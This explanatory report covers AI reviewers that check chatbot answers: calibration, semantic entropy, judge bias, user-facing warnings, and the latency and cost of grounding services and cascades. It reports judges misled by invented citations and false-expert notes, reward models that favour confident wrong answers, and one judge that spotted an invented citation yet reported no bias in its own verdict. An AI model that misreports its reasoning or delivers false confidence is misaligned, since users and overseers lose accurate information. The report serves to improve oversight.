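Some critics object to the whole approach, arguing that a second model gives another opinion, not a verification. If the reviewer approves a draft that cites a source, the approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the source correctly, misread the passage, accepted an invented citation or repeated the primary model's assumption.

Because judges can share errors, their agreement can seem more conclusive than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared pairs of AI systems and found that in up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only if the judges' errors were treated as independent.

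The critics recommend ordinary software for questions that have exact answers. A program can check whether a cited web page exists, whether a quotation appears in the document and whether the document is recent enough. In the Olympic example, it could show that the newspaper article dates from 1902, two years before the Games. A simple rule could then prevent the reviewer from treating the article as proof of where the Games took place.

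A second model that catches some errors is useful even if its approval of the remaining answers is weak evidence and, as critics rightly say, doesn't establish that they are true. Exact checks are also limited. A program can find an invented quotation, but it will pass a genuine quotation from a source that is wrong, and it often can't determine whether a passage supports a claim that is worded differently.

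The two methods therefore work best together. Software can remove broken citations and retrieve the relevant passages, so the model can answer a narrower question, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

### Evidence matters most for factual answers

The best-supported way to improve reviews of factual answers is to give the reviewer evidence that can settle the claim. Without evidence, the reviewer must already have learned the fact, which is why Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tests of knowledge. A model that incorrectly places the 1904 Olympics in Chicago will probably approve its own draft containing that error in a fresh session. An official report on the Games in St. Louis would give the same model good reason to flag the draft.

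This conclusion combines results from medical images, office tasks and question-answering tests. None of these studies compared same-model and cross-model reviewers, with and without a search, on ordinary chatbot answers. Even with a search, the reviewer may get the wrong page or misread the right one.

A company should prioritize evidence first and a strong reviewer second. If two models are equally capable, it makes sense to choose the one that didn't write the draft, because models are especially likely to accept their own errors. But replacing a strong same-model reviewer with a weaker model from another developer could easily make the review worse. A fresh context is worth having because it costs little, though on its own it has shown only a small benefit.

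A better experiment would use mistakes that a primary model made in real conversations. It would have that model and an equally accurate one from another developer review the same answers, each with and without search. Comparing the two reviewers would show how much changing developers helps, and comparing the reviews done with and without search would show how much evidence helps.

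## Can a reviewer detect overconfidence, and do its warnings help users?

A reviewer can detect some overconfidence, but it tends to miss the most misleading kind, a false claim that the answering model repeats with the same certainty every time. Warnings can help users when each one marks a particular claim and shows the evidence against it. General labels such as "low confidence" have had only small effects in experiments.

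If a reviewer finds evidence that settles a claim, it can correct the claim, and the original wording hardly matters. A confidence check is for claims that the available evidence doesn't settle. Suppose a model only vaguely remembers the 1904 Olympics and guesses where they were held. If it writes "The Games were certainly in St. Louis", it is right by luck, and "certainly" is overconfident. If it writes "The Games may have been in Chicago, but I'm not sure", it is wrong, but it has warned the user. A factual check should pass the first answer and flag the second, while a confidence check should do the opposite.

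### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence in each answer, and gets six right. The simplest measure of its calibration is the gap between 90% and 60%, or 30 percentage points. When a model states several levels of confidence, researchers often group its answers by level, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They call the result the "expected calibration error". All ten answers in the example belong to one group, so its expected calibration error is 0.30.

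A model that stated 60% for all ten answers would have an error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the four wrong answers. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = 0.33

Lower scores are better. A model that stated 60% for every answer would score 0.24. A model that stated 90% for the six right answers and 10% for the four wrong ones would score 0.01, although its expected calibration error would be 0.10. A reviewer would find that model the most useful of the three, because its confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

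Ten answers are enough to reveal only severe overconfidence. A model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer out of ten about 1% of the time and eight or fewer 26% of the time, so a score of six is strong evidence of overconfidence but a score of eight is weak evidence. No calibration measure can show that a single answer was overconfident, since one answer is either right or wrong.

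### Comparing the wording with the odds

To judge a single claim, a reviewer has to estimate how much confidence the wording conveys and how likely the claim is to be true. The table gives invented figures for four claims.

| Claim in the draft | Confidence conveyed | Estimated chance it is true | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 1904 Games were in Chicago." | 95% | 2% | Correct it |
| "Homer was born on Chios." | 95% | 20% | Soften it |
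| "Hicks probably took about three and a half hours." | 75% | 80% | Leave it |
| "The 1904 Games may have been in St. Louis." | 50% | 99% | Remove the hedge |

The last claim is underconfident. A reviewer that only adds hedges would not correct it, and users would eventually learn that "may" carries no information.

The first estimate is harder to make than it looks, because people attach different numbers to the same words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which individuals differed widely over what "very confident" means. Statements without a hedge are also ambiguous, because people use them both for things they know and for things they merely believe. A company therefore has to choose how to interpret each kind of phrase, and some users will interpret it differently.

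Estimating the probability that the claim is true is even harder. The reviewer can ask the primary model the same question repeatedly, compare several models' answers, or state its own confidence.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time. Simply comparing the wording of its answers exaggerates the variation, because "St. Louis" and "The Games took place in St. Louis, Missouri" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal dealt with this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in Nature in 2024. Their method collects several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates how evenly the answers spread across the groups. In a simple version, *p* is the share of answers in each group:

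semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂(*p*)

If five of a model's ten answers are Chicago and five are St. Louis, the entropy is 1. It falls to 0.88 if the split is seven to three, and to 0 if all ten answers are the same city. High entropy suggests that the model's answer is unreliable, so a reviewer should flag the word "certainly" in that answer.

Later methods changed parts of this procedure. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of all-or-nothing groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict the entropy from the model's activations during one answer, so the model doesn't have to generate ten. However, accidental clues in the wording of older benchmarks can inflate a detector's score.

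The main weakness of repeated sampling is that it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that has wrongly learned that Chicago hosted the 1904 Olympics will name Chicago ten times out of ten, and a model that has learned the correct answer will name St. Louis ten times out of ten. Both get an entropy of 0, so the reviewer would approve the word "certainly" in either answer. Strong models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that ten Claude attempts agreed on the same wrong value.

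Variation can also be harmless. If a user asks for the name of any city that has hosted the Olympics, a model might answer Athens, Tokyo and Paris on three attempts. The entropy is high, but every answer is right. A reviewer that treated the variation as a sign of uncertainty would add a needless hedge.

### Other models and stated confidence

Comparing different models can expose an error that one model makes every time. If the primary model's answer is always Chicago and the reviewer's is always St. Louis, the disagreement is a reason to doubt an answer worded as "certainly Chicago", even though each model is consistent. The method fails when the models share the error. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on about one in eleven of their unanimous verdicts, so even unanimity justified only "very probably".

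The simplest method is to ask the reviewer how likely the claim is to be true, but the reviewer may be overconfident too. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models acting as judges stated significantly more confidence than their accuracy warranted. If a reviewer states 95% confidence in claims that are true only 70% of the time, it will approve "almost certainly" where "probably" would be right. Tian and colleagues improved calibration by combining several judges, although errors the judges share limit the improvement.

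A company could also correct the reviewer's confidence using answers that people have already checked. If claims the reviewer rates at 90% prove true 60% of the time, the product can treat every 90% as 60%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another, and treats the risk that it won't as a separate way for judges to go wrong. Suppose the company fits its correction on obscure history questions and then applies it to basic arithmetic, where the reviewer's 90% claims are true 99% of the time. The product would hedge sums that are almost always right. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject would therefore need checked answers from many subjects.

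### Do judges mark down hedged answers?

A reviewer could also make overconfidence worse. If it approves firm answers more often than cautious ones, a product that generates drafts until one passes will tend to deliver the firmest draft, whether or not it is the best.

Several studies have found that LLM judges prefer answers that don't express uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers and measures how judges respond. In one half of the benchmark, the judge assesses a single answer, which resembles review, and in the other half it chooses between two. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) summarises the finding as a penalty for expressions of uncertainty.

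*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive. With a baseline prompt, this shifted the judges' verdicts by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was at most 2 points under one prompting method and 8 to 14 points under another.

The bias also appears in the reward models that developers use to score a language model's answers during training, which teach it to produce answers that score well. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, comparing answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A capable reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong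 ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then found and removed a pattern in the reward models' activations that corresponded to hedging. After the change, each model tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it hadn't. The models evidently had some information about their own reliability that a general penalty on hedging had masked. These are small models built for training, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, so the size of the penalty may differ in a frontier reviewer. The result does offer one explanation for why primary models sound so confident.

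The newest evidence is more favourable to judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA. In the first test, another model added phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the wrong answers and phrases such as "It is possible that" to the right ones. In the second, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, while the right answers stayed plain. The table shows how often three judges chose the right answer, with and without a warning about the bias.

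| Judge | Assertive wording | With warning | Invented citations | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Tone alone rarely led these judges to the wrong answer, but false authority often did. Gemma did no better than guessing until its prompt included a warning. For invented citations, asking a judge to criticise its own verdict helped less than the warning did. Claude initially chose the wrong answer in 106 pairs. The warning corrected 62 of these, and self-criticism corrected 28. When self-criticism failed, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still reported no bias in its verdict.

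The judges' task was easier than real review because they saw a right answer beside each wrong one and may already have known the answers to TruthfulQA's questions. A reviewer that reads one draft about an obscure subject has neither advantage and may rely more on tone. Yin and colleagues don't report results for the same pairs in neutral wording, so the judges might have made some of the same mistakes without the hedges.

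Judges that can use tools to check an answer can still be misled by false authority. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, two judges inspected a database transfer, one of them after receiving a false note from a supposed expert. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the judge with the note deferred to it and failed the transfer, scoring it 0.70. The other judge scored it 0.99.

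### Overconfidence in consumer chatbots

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing how chatbots handle uncertainty over time. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the project's first report was scheduled for mid-October 2026. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers on factuality, timeliness, consistency, balance on civic questions, and transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

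The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a model's answers changed from one occasion to another, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

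A missing qualification can make a claim overconfident. For example, a draft might say that patients pay for NHS prescriptions, which is true in England but not in the rest of the UK. A reviewer could find an official page about England that supports the sentence and pass it. To catch and fix the problem, the reviewer would have to check where the claim applies, then either name the country or ask the user which one they live in.

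Repeated sampling would catch only some of these faults. It is well suited to the inconsistent answers, since asking the same question every day is the same method done slowly. It would miss an out-of-date figure or an English rule that the model gives every time.

The project used only 22 questions about British public life, so it can't give an error rate for chatbots in general. Its findings are consistent with the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, which Computer Weekly quotes in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The report found that leading models still give confident wrong answers "at significant rates". According to the report, people often follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

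### Warnings about particular claims

A flag shown to users helps only if it changes what they believe. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested this with claims about an online shop's visitors, such as the share who came from email. In each of two experiments, 90 people whose work involved data analysis each rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the claims, a third also saw the code behind them, and a third saw a panel with the steps and figures behind each claim.

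All the claims in the first experiment were true, but four of the ten in the second were false. The panel group saw the false claims and the conflicting figures or steps in red. The table gives the average ratings.

| What people saw | True claims, first experiment | True claims, second experiment | False claims, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Claims and code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
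| Claims and panel | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims couldn't tell true from false, and on average rated the false ones slightly higher. The panel and red marking lowered the rating of false claims by almost four points on a seven-point scale. Seeing code also helped, but much less, perhaps because people had to find the mistake in it themselves.

This experiment tested warnings under ideal conditions, because red appeared on every false claim and on no true one. It therefore can't show how people would have treated a missed error or a false alarm. It also can't separate the effect of the red marking from that of the evidence, since people may have worked through the figures or simply accepted that red meant wrong. They also rated the claims without having to make any decision based on them.

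The second experiment also suggests a commercial reason not to show flags, because a company that reveals its chatbot's mistakes may be trusted less than one that hides them. People in the panel group rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 in the code group, where the same number of errors were harder to see. The claims-only group's rating of 1.37 was not significantly different from the panel group's.

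### Labels on whole answers

Many designs instead put one confidence label on the whole answer. In 2025, Warren and colleagues from the University of Copenhagen, Meta and OpenAI studied such labels through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Each answer came with a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), links to sources, sources with confident or cautious wording, or nothing extra. People rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

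The labels had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. Among people who saw some sign of confidence, those shown high confidence rated accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did. People were more sceptical of medical answers than of the others, whichever design they saw.

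Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with text labels or source links than with percentages, but the difference was less than a sixth of a standard deviation. The differences between designs disappeared once people knew. Trust then differed by almost two standard deviations between right and wrong answers, rising by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and falling by 1.4 after a wrong one. The fall was larger, on average, among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be the safer choice, since people resent a confident error more than needless doubt.

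Each person in this experiment saw only one answer, so nobody had a chance to learn whether the labels were reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accurate labels are useless. People might give a label more attention if it proved right week after week.

Wording inside the answer can have a larger effect. Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne point out in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

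### Do people read unflagged text as verified?

One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight people are too few to tell how common each interpretation is.

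A missing warning may be as ambiguous as a label. The clearest evidence comes from research on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate, including false ones that nobody had checked. When they also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect on people's willingness to share unmarked headlines disappeared, because an unmarked headline no longer seemed to have passed a check. A chatbot could similarly mark which claims the reviewer checked and supported, and which it didn't check.

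Users can reasonably trust unflagged text a little more. In an earlier example, 10% of all answers were wrong, compared with 4.5% of those a reviewer left unflagged, even though it missed 40% of errors. Treating that 4.5% as zero would be a mistake, especially when the remaining errors are the fluent, consistent ones that users are also least likely to notice.

Users differ in how much they check for themselves. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 of the 1,000 people never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 always did, and the rest did so some of the time. On average, people were evenly balanced on whether they assumed AI answers were accurate unless proven otherwise.

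Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which ones they opened. The number of answers people checked ranged from none to all six. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on anything about the answer. Those who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used a web search were not. People chose their own sources, so this doesn't prove that a second AI caused the improvement.

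A warm, friendly style also made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. A reviewer that looks only for words such as "certainly" would miss this, because an answer's tone can lead people to trust it too much even if the answer doesn't claim any level of confidence.

### When warnings come too often

False alarms can harm users who believe them. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. If people respond to a red mark on a true claim as they did to the accurate marks in Law and colleagues' experiment, they will reject the claim with some confidence.

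Users may also stop paying attention to warnings if many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied this outside AI, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine, so if half were genuine, they responded to about half. Chatbot users may behave differently, since they can read the claim before deciding whether to heed a warning, but the pattern suggests that false alarms could lead them to ignore correct warnings too.

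A reviewer that detects fewer errors can help users avoid more of them if a larger share of its flags is correct. The reviewer in the earlier example checks 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and raises 14 correct flags and 49 false alarms, so only 22% of its flags are correct. If users respond in proportion, acting on 22% of flags, and can't tell which are correct, they will act on about three of the 14 correct ones. If the company raises the threshold so that the reviewer raises only ten correct flags and five false alarms, two-thirds of the flags will be correct, and users who respond in proportion will act on about seven of the ten correct ones.

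When a product relies on users to act on warnings, each false alarm makes them less likely to act on later ones. The rule for setting a threshold from the harm of each kind of error leaves out this effect because it treats each flag separately. The best threshold is therefore likely to be higher than the rule suggests, unless each warning comes with evidence that lets users judge it for themselves.

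## How much delay and cost does review add?

A check by a small specialised model can add less than a tenth of a second, while one by a large model that searches through documents can add several minutes. Waiting for the finished draft often adds more delay than the check itself. Chat products normally show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a full review can't be completed until the whole draft is written. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running language models, puts typical writing time at 5 to 30 seconds. A user who would otherwise have started reading almost at once has to wait for both the draft and the check.

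### Holding, checking in pieces and correcting later

The safest option is to hold the whole answer until the reviewer finishes, so the user never sees an error that the reviewer catches. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this as the default in the company's toolkit for adding checks to a product.

A product can instead check the answer in pieces and release each piece once it passes. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, does this by default for streamed answers, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). But the user may already have read the earlier pieces when a later one fails. With the Olympic draft, a reviewer might pass the sentence about Chicago and then catch the false marathon time. The product would then have to stop or change the answer partway through, after the user had begun to trust it.

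Smaller pieces appear sooner but give the reviewer less context. NVIDIA considers pieces of 200 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) better for hallucination checks. Pieces of 128 tokens are faster, but the check may miss problems that span two of them. If a long answer places the Games in Chicago at the start and in St. Louis at the end, a reviewer that reads one piece at a time will miss the contradiction.

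Some faults only become clear at the end of an answer. For example, AWS's relevance check counts a whole answer as relevant to the question if any part of it is. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* warns that a streamed answer can therefore reach the user in full before the check marks it as irrelevant.

The fastest option is to show the text immediately and check it in the background. AWS's version blocks the rest of the answer once it finds a problem, but the user has already received the earlier text. Microsoft offers a similar mode in which the warning can lag by up to about 1,000 characters. These modes were designed mainly for harmful content, but a fact check that ran the same way would have the same weakness. The Olympic draft is about 250 characters long, so a user could read it and paste it into an email before any warning arrived.

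The table compares the options for a hypothetical answer of 1,000 tokens, with 25 tokens in each sentence. In this example, the model starts writing after half a second and produces 50 tokens a second.

| Method | First text, with a 0.15-second check | First text, with a 3-second judge | What the user may have read before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 20.7 s | 23.5 s | Nothing |
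| Check 200-token pieces | 4.7 s | 7.5 s | Earlier pieces |
| Check each sentence | 1.2 s | 4.0 s | Earlier sentences |
| Correct after display | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | The error and the text after it |

If the product holds the whole answer until it has been checked, replacing the slow judge with the fast check saves less than three seconds out of 23.5. Speed matters more when the product checks each sentence separately. A three-second judge would need two minutes to check the 40 sentences one at a time, so the product would have to check several at once.

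### HaluGate's three small models

HaluGate, which vLLM introduced in December 2025, is a cascade designed to make the check itself very fast. Instead of a large judge, it uses three small models that can run on an ordinary processor. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The primary model looks this up with a tool, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. The model nevertheless drafts an answer that gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate then works as follows:

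1. The first model has already read the user's prompt and decided whether it calls for facts. The question about the tower does, but a request for a poem about autumn doesn't, so a poem would skip the remaining steps.
2. The software looks for tool results to compare with the draft. If there are none, it labels the answer as unverified and stops.
3. The second model reads the tool results, the question and the draft, and marks each token of the draft as supported or unsupported. It joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases, here "1950" and "500 meters".
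4. The third model compares each suspect phrase with the tool results and classifies it as contradicted, unsupported or supported. Both phrases are contradicted. If the tool results had supported one of them, HaluGate would have dropped that flag as a false alarm.

The product can then block the answer, add a warning or simply record the problem.

vLLM reports that the full check adds 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish. It estimates that GPT-4 would take 2 to 5 seconds as a judge and cost 1 to 3 cents per request. These are the developers' own figures, and they describe no test behind the estimate for GPT-4.

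Each HaluGate total equals the sum of the figures for its steps, so vLLM may have added up those figures rather than timing whole requests. Few requests are slow at every step, so the true 99th percentile could well be lower for short documents. It would be higher for long ones, because the second model alone takes about 365 milliseconds to process 16,000 tokens of context.

HaluGate trades accuracy for speed. On its own, the second model misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The third model can remove false alarms but can't recover phrases the second model never marked, so the full cascade must also miss nearly half of hallucinations unless vLLM changed the second model's threshold. vLLM publishes no miss rate for the whole system.

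HaluGate also can't check an answer if the primary model used no tool or document. If a model wrote from memory that Chicago hosted the 1904 Olympics, HaluGate could only label the answer as unverified.

### Grounding checks from cloud companies

Developers can also pay a cloud company to check answers. The main descriptions of these services are OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* and the AWS guide to contextual grounding. All four services check whether an answer is supported by documents the developer supplies, not whether it is true. The table also uses size limits from a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* and a claim from Amazon's 2024 launch, covered in VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*.

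| Service | Size limits | Published delay | Published detection figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default model | None stated | Median 7.1 s, 95th percentile 43 s | 79% of flags correct when it catches 95% of errors |
| AWS | Answer 5,000 characters, question 1,000, sources 100,000 | None | Filters over 75% of hallucinations |
| Microsoft | Answer 7,500 characters, sources 55,000 | None | None |
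| Google Cloud | Answer 4,096 words and punctuation marks, 200 source texts of 10,000 characters | Under 0.5 s | None |

OpenAI publishes the most about its service, which searches a store of documents and flags claims that the documents contradict or don't support. OpenAI tested it on 300 statements, half of them unsupported, about three companies' financial filings. The 79% figure implies that the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, flagged about a quarter of the acceptable statements. If only 10% of a product's claims were unsupported, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

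Using a larger model, GPT-5, didn't help. It took 34 seconds at the median and almost nine minutes at the 95th percentile, and when it caught 95% of the errors, only 67% of its flags were correct. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better. In OpenAI's tests, not asking for written reasons cut the median delay by 40% on average without hurting detection.

Adding documents can also make the check less reliable. When the document store grew from 1 to 105 megabytes, GPT-4.1 mini's median delay stayed at around seven seconds, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% to 72% at a setting that caught 90% of errors. OpenAI attributes the drop to the extra irrelevant material in a larger store, which may lead the search to return passages that resemble the claim without showing whether it is true.

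Google Cloud says developers can run its check on every answer without much slowdown. It gives a figure of half a second but doesn't specify whether that is an average or a maximum. The check treats each sentence as one claim and requires support for every part of it. In Google Cloud's example, the documents say that Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *Titanic*, so the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" fails as a whole. This rule is strict, but the result doesn't identify which half of the sentence to correct.

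AWS scores each answer for grounding and relevance, and blocks it if either score falls below a threshold the developer sets. The default version, Classic, marks down anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference, and doesn't support conversational use. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the newer Standard version if strict grounding blocks too many valid answers. Amazon says the check filters over 75% of hallucinations, which would imply that it misses up to 25%, but without a false alarm rate this doesn't show how useful the check is.

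AWS also sells a separate check that uses formal logic to test answers against a set of rules. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This could mean that the check passes 99% of correct answers, or that 99% of the answers it passes are correct. Neither would give the share of wrong answers that the check misses, and "up to" means that 99% is the best case.

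Microsoft trained a language model specifically to judge whether a source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Microsoft said at the time that developers had been using a general model, which missed too many ungrounded claims. The service has a fast mode for live products and a slower, more expensive mode that gives reasons. It can also rewrite ungrounded text. Microsoft has optimised the service only for English.

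A check can also fail without anyone noticing. If the model behind OpenAI's service returns garbled output, the service records the answer as "not flagged" and puts an error message in the details. A developer who reads only the verdict would mistake the failed check for a pass. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported a similar problem with a preview version of Microsoft's service. It flagged a 750-character text but not a 751-character one, although the stated limit was 7,500 characters. Microsoft may have fixed this since, but developers should still test any such service with long answers that contain known errors.

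### A low average can hide long waits

A cascade keeps the average delay low by rarely using the slow judge. Suppose 60% of prompts skip review and 40% go through a 0.15-second check. A tenth of those checked, or 4% of all prompts, then go to a three-second judge.

| Route | Share of prompts | Added delay | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60% | 0 s | 0 s |
| Fast check only | 36% | 0.15 s | 0.054 s |
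| Fast check and judge | 4% | 3.15 s | 0.126 s |

Review adds an average of 0.18 seconds, which few users would notice, but on 4% of prompts the user waits more than three seconds. The 95th percentile is only 0.15 seconds because these long waits all fall above it. If the slow prompts are spread randomly, someone who sends 20 prompts in a day has about a 56% chance of at least one long wait.

Real judges are also slower on some days and for some requests. If 40,000 of every million prompts reached a judge with the same delays as OpenAI's default check, 20,000 reviews would take more than seven seconds and 2,000 would take more than 43 seconds. A company can set a time limit, but when a review exceeds it, the company has to either deliver an unreviewed answer or withhold one that may be correct.

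The judge can't catch errors that the cheap check misses, as with DoorDash's two-tier check, and neither can catch errors in answers that skip review. Sending more answers to the judge would catch more errors but make more users wait.

### What a million reviewed answers cost

The cheapest judges available in late 2026 are decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing anything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them with ordinary language models. TypeSafe's Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and Perplexity's Decider costs $0.02. Neither charges for output.

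The ordinary judges were low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges, including Jev, judged the same 5,003 items, each a piece of text paired with one criterion. Jev's verdicts cost 6.3 cents in total, and the ordinary judges' verdicts cost 29 to 325 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time.

Suppose a product delivers a million answers a day, each with five claims to check. That is five million verdicts a day, about a thousand times as many as in the study. The table scales the study's costs to that volume. In the cascade, Jev checks 40% of the answers and an ordinary judge rechecks 4%.

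| Ordinary judge | Judge on every claim, per day | Cascade with Jev, per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1,830 | $98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4,160 | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20,500 | $840 |

Using Jev alone on every claim would cost about $63 a day. These figures apply if each claim needs about as much text as an item in the study, and they exclude the cost of splitting answers into claims, searching for evidence and writing new drafts. Long source documents could raise the cost considerably.

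In this example, choosing a more expensive judge affects the total cost more than anything else. GPT-5.6 Terra, the next model up from Luna, cost 233 times as much as Jev, or about $14,700 a day to check every claim. Putting all the criteria for a text into one request saved about 45% with Luna and Gemini, so checking an answer's claims together can be much cheaper than checking them separately.

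### Cheaper judges that make the same errors

Decision models were often as accurate as the ordinary judges. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, Jev and the Decider, with three ordinary judges on nine sets of texts that people had already graded, making 27 comparisons for each model. Jev was significantly less accurate in four comparisons and significantly more accurate in four, while the Decider was significantly less accurate in five and significantly more accurate in eight. Both were also faster, with the ordinary judges taking 5 to 350 times as long to finish the whole job, depending on the setup.

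Ordinary judges often repeat decision models' most confident errors, even though the two work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts and looked at the ordinary judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with 48%.

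Some of these may not be real errors. Most of the items came from sets that several people had graded, and the graders had disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors in those sets. The Decider may also have learned some errors from OpenAI's models, because its developers used GPT-5.6 Sol to label part of its training data.

The study's cascades gained little accuracy because of these repeated errors. The decision model kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to an ordinary judge. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though the researchers chose its threshold after seeing the results. When the second stage used more expensive judges, the largest gain over the best single judge at either price level was 1.7 points.

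Cascades matched the best ordinary judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets when Jev went first, and on six when the Decider did. Shared errors make this saving easier to achieve. When Jev is confident and wrong, an ordinary judge would probably have made the same error, so skipping that judge loses little accuracy.

The study's judges graded texts such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, which differs from checking facts. The second stage always relied on another model's judgment and never ran a search. A company that wants its cascade to catch more errors in factual answers should probably send doubtful claims to a reviewer that can look them up, but the user may then wait several seconds longer.
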